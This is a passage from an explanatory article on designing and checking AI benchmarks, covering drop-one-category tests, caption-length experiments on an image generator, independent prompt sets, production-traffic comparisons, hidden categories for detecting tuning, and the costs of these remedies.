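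There is less direct evidence on how fast users' requests change. The recent fashion for pictures of people hugging their younger selves suggests that they can change within months. A designer with access to logs could measure this by labelling a random sample of requests every few months and comparing the proportions of each label.

### Tests for narrowness

The simplest check is to drop one category at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Here are two invented models:

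| | Coding | Law | Medicine | Writing | Average | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| **Model B** | 62 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

Model A still wins if the designer drops law, medicine or writing, but loses without coding. The claim that A is the better model therefore depends on the coding prompts, and the designer should say so. This check needs no new prompts, but it can't reveal problems caused by categories missing from the set.

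Designers can test an axis in the same way by changing its level. The developers of *i1* (2026), an image generator, trained several versions on the same pictures, some with short captions and some with long ones. They then tested them on GenEval's short prompts and on longer rewrites of the same prompts:

| Training captions | Original short prompts | Long rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.60 |
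| All long | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Which model scores higher depends on the length of the prompt, even when the requested objects are the same. Repeating each short prompt 12 times raised the second model's score from 0.17 to 0.49, so much of its trouble was with short text rather than drawing the objects. A set with only short prompts would be too narrow for choosing a model for people who write long prompts, or for a product that rewrites prompts automatically.

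A stronger test is to have a second team build another set for the same population from its own sources, without seeing the first. Splitting one set in half isn't a substitute, because both halves share the same omissions.

The results will differ a little by chance. Suppose each set has 500 prompts, and both models pass about 70% of them. If the models' results are unrelated from prompt to prompt, chance alone could easily change the gap between them by eight points from one set to the other. If A leads by eight points on the first set and trails by four on the second, the gap changes by 12 points, which suggests a real difference between the sets.

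The most direct way to check whether a benchmark reflects everyday use is to compare it with fresh prompts from users. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built its own version of IFEval from 1,000 real requests. More of its instructions were about JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data, than in public tests. A model that follows rules about paragraphs and keywords well might still make mistakes with JSON.

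Even this set isn't a random sample of the company's requests. Only about a third of the sampled requests passed the automatic filters, which required instructions that software could check. Rules about tone or role-play, which the company's assistants also have to follow, are probably harder to include. Designers who use fresh prompts to look for gaps should have people judge at least some of the requests that software can't check.

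A designer can detect tuning by keeping some categories unpublished. Hiding only the prompts within published categories isn't enough, because a model trained on landlord letters will also do well on a hidden prompt that asks for one. Comparing improvements is more informative than comparing scores, because the hidden categories may be harder. If a new version of a model gains 18 points on the published categories and two on the hidden ones, tuning is a likely explanation, though the skills the hidden categories test may be slower to improve.

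### What the remedies cost

A broader set has fewer prompts per category unless the designer writes more. The stratified alternative to Arena-Hard separated 84% of model pairs overall, but within single categories this fell to 69–78% using win rates and 51–67% using Elo ratings. A designer with a fixed budget may do better to cover 10 categories well than 40 badly, and to limit the benchmark's claims to those 10.

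Independent sets and repeated checks also take time and money. *The Wording Effect* (2026) introduced BenchDrift, which tests whether scores change when prompts are reworded. The paper describes it as too expensive for every evaluation and better suited to periodic audits. The same is probably true of building a second set. Dropping categories takes almost no time or money, so it can be part of every report.

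Secrecy makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Miller and Tang, for example, criticise Chatbot Arena for not disclosing its prompts. Hidden categories also become known over time. IFBench's 58 kinds of instruction were new to models when it came out, but the paper lists them all, so developers can now train on them. *LIFT* (2026), another test of instruction-following, publishes its training set and the code that made it, which lets other researchers produce fresh prompts but also makes it easier for developers to train models for the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish most categories, keep a few secret, and release those when new ones replace them.

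Replacing prompts breaks comparisons over time. The best generators of 2025 scored nearly full marks on GenEval but got only about a third of GenEval 2's prompts completely right. Plotting the two scores on one graph would wrongly suggest that the models had become worse. Kamath and colleagues had people judge the same eight models on both tests, which at least shows how the old scores relate to the new ones. Designers who refresh a set regularly can also run several models on both versions, and can keep some old prompts for as long as models still fail them.
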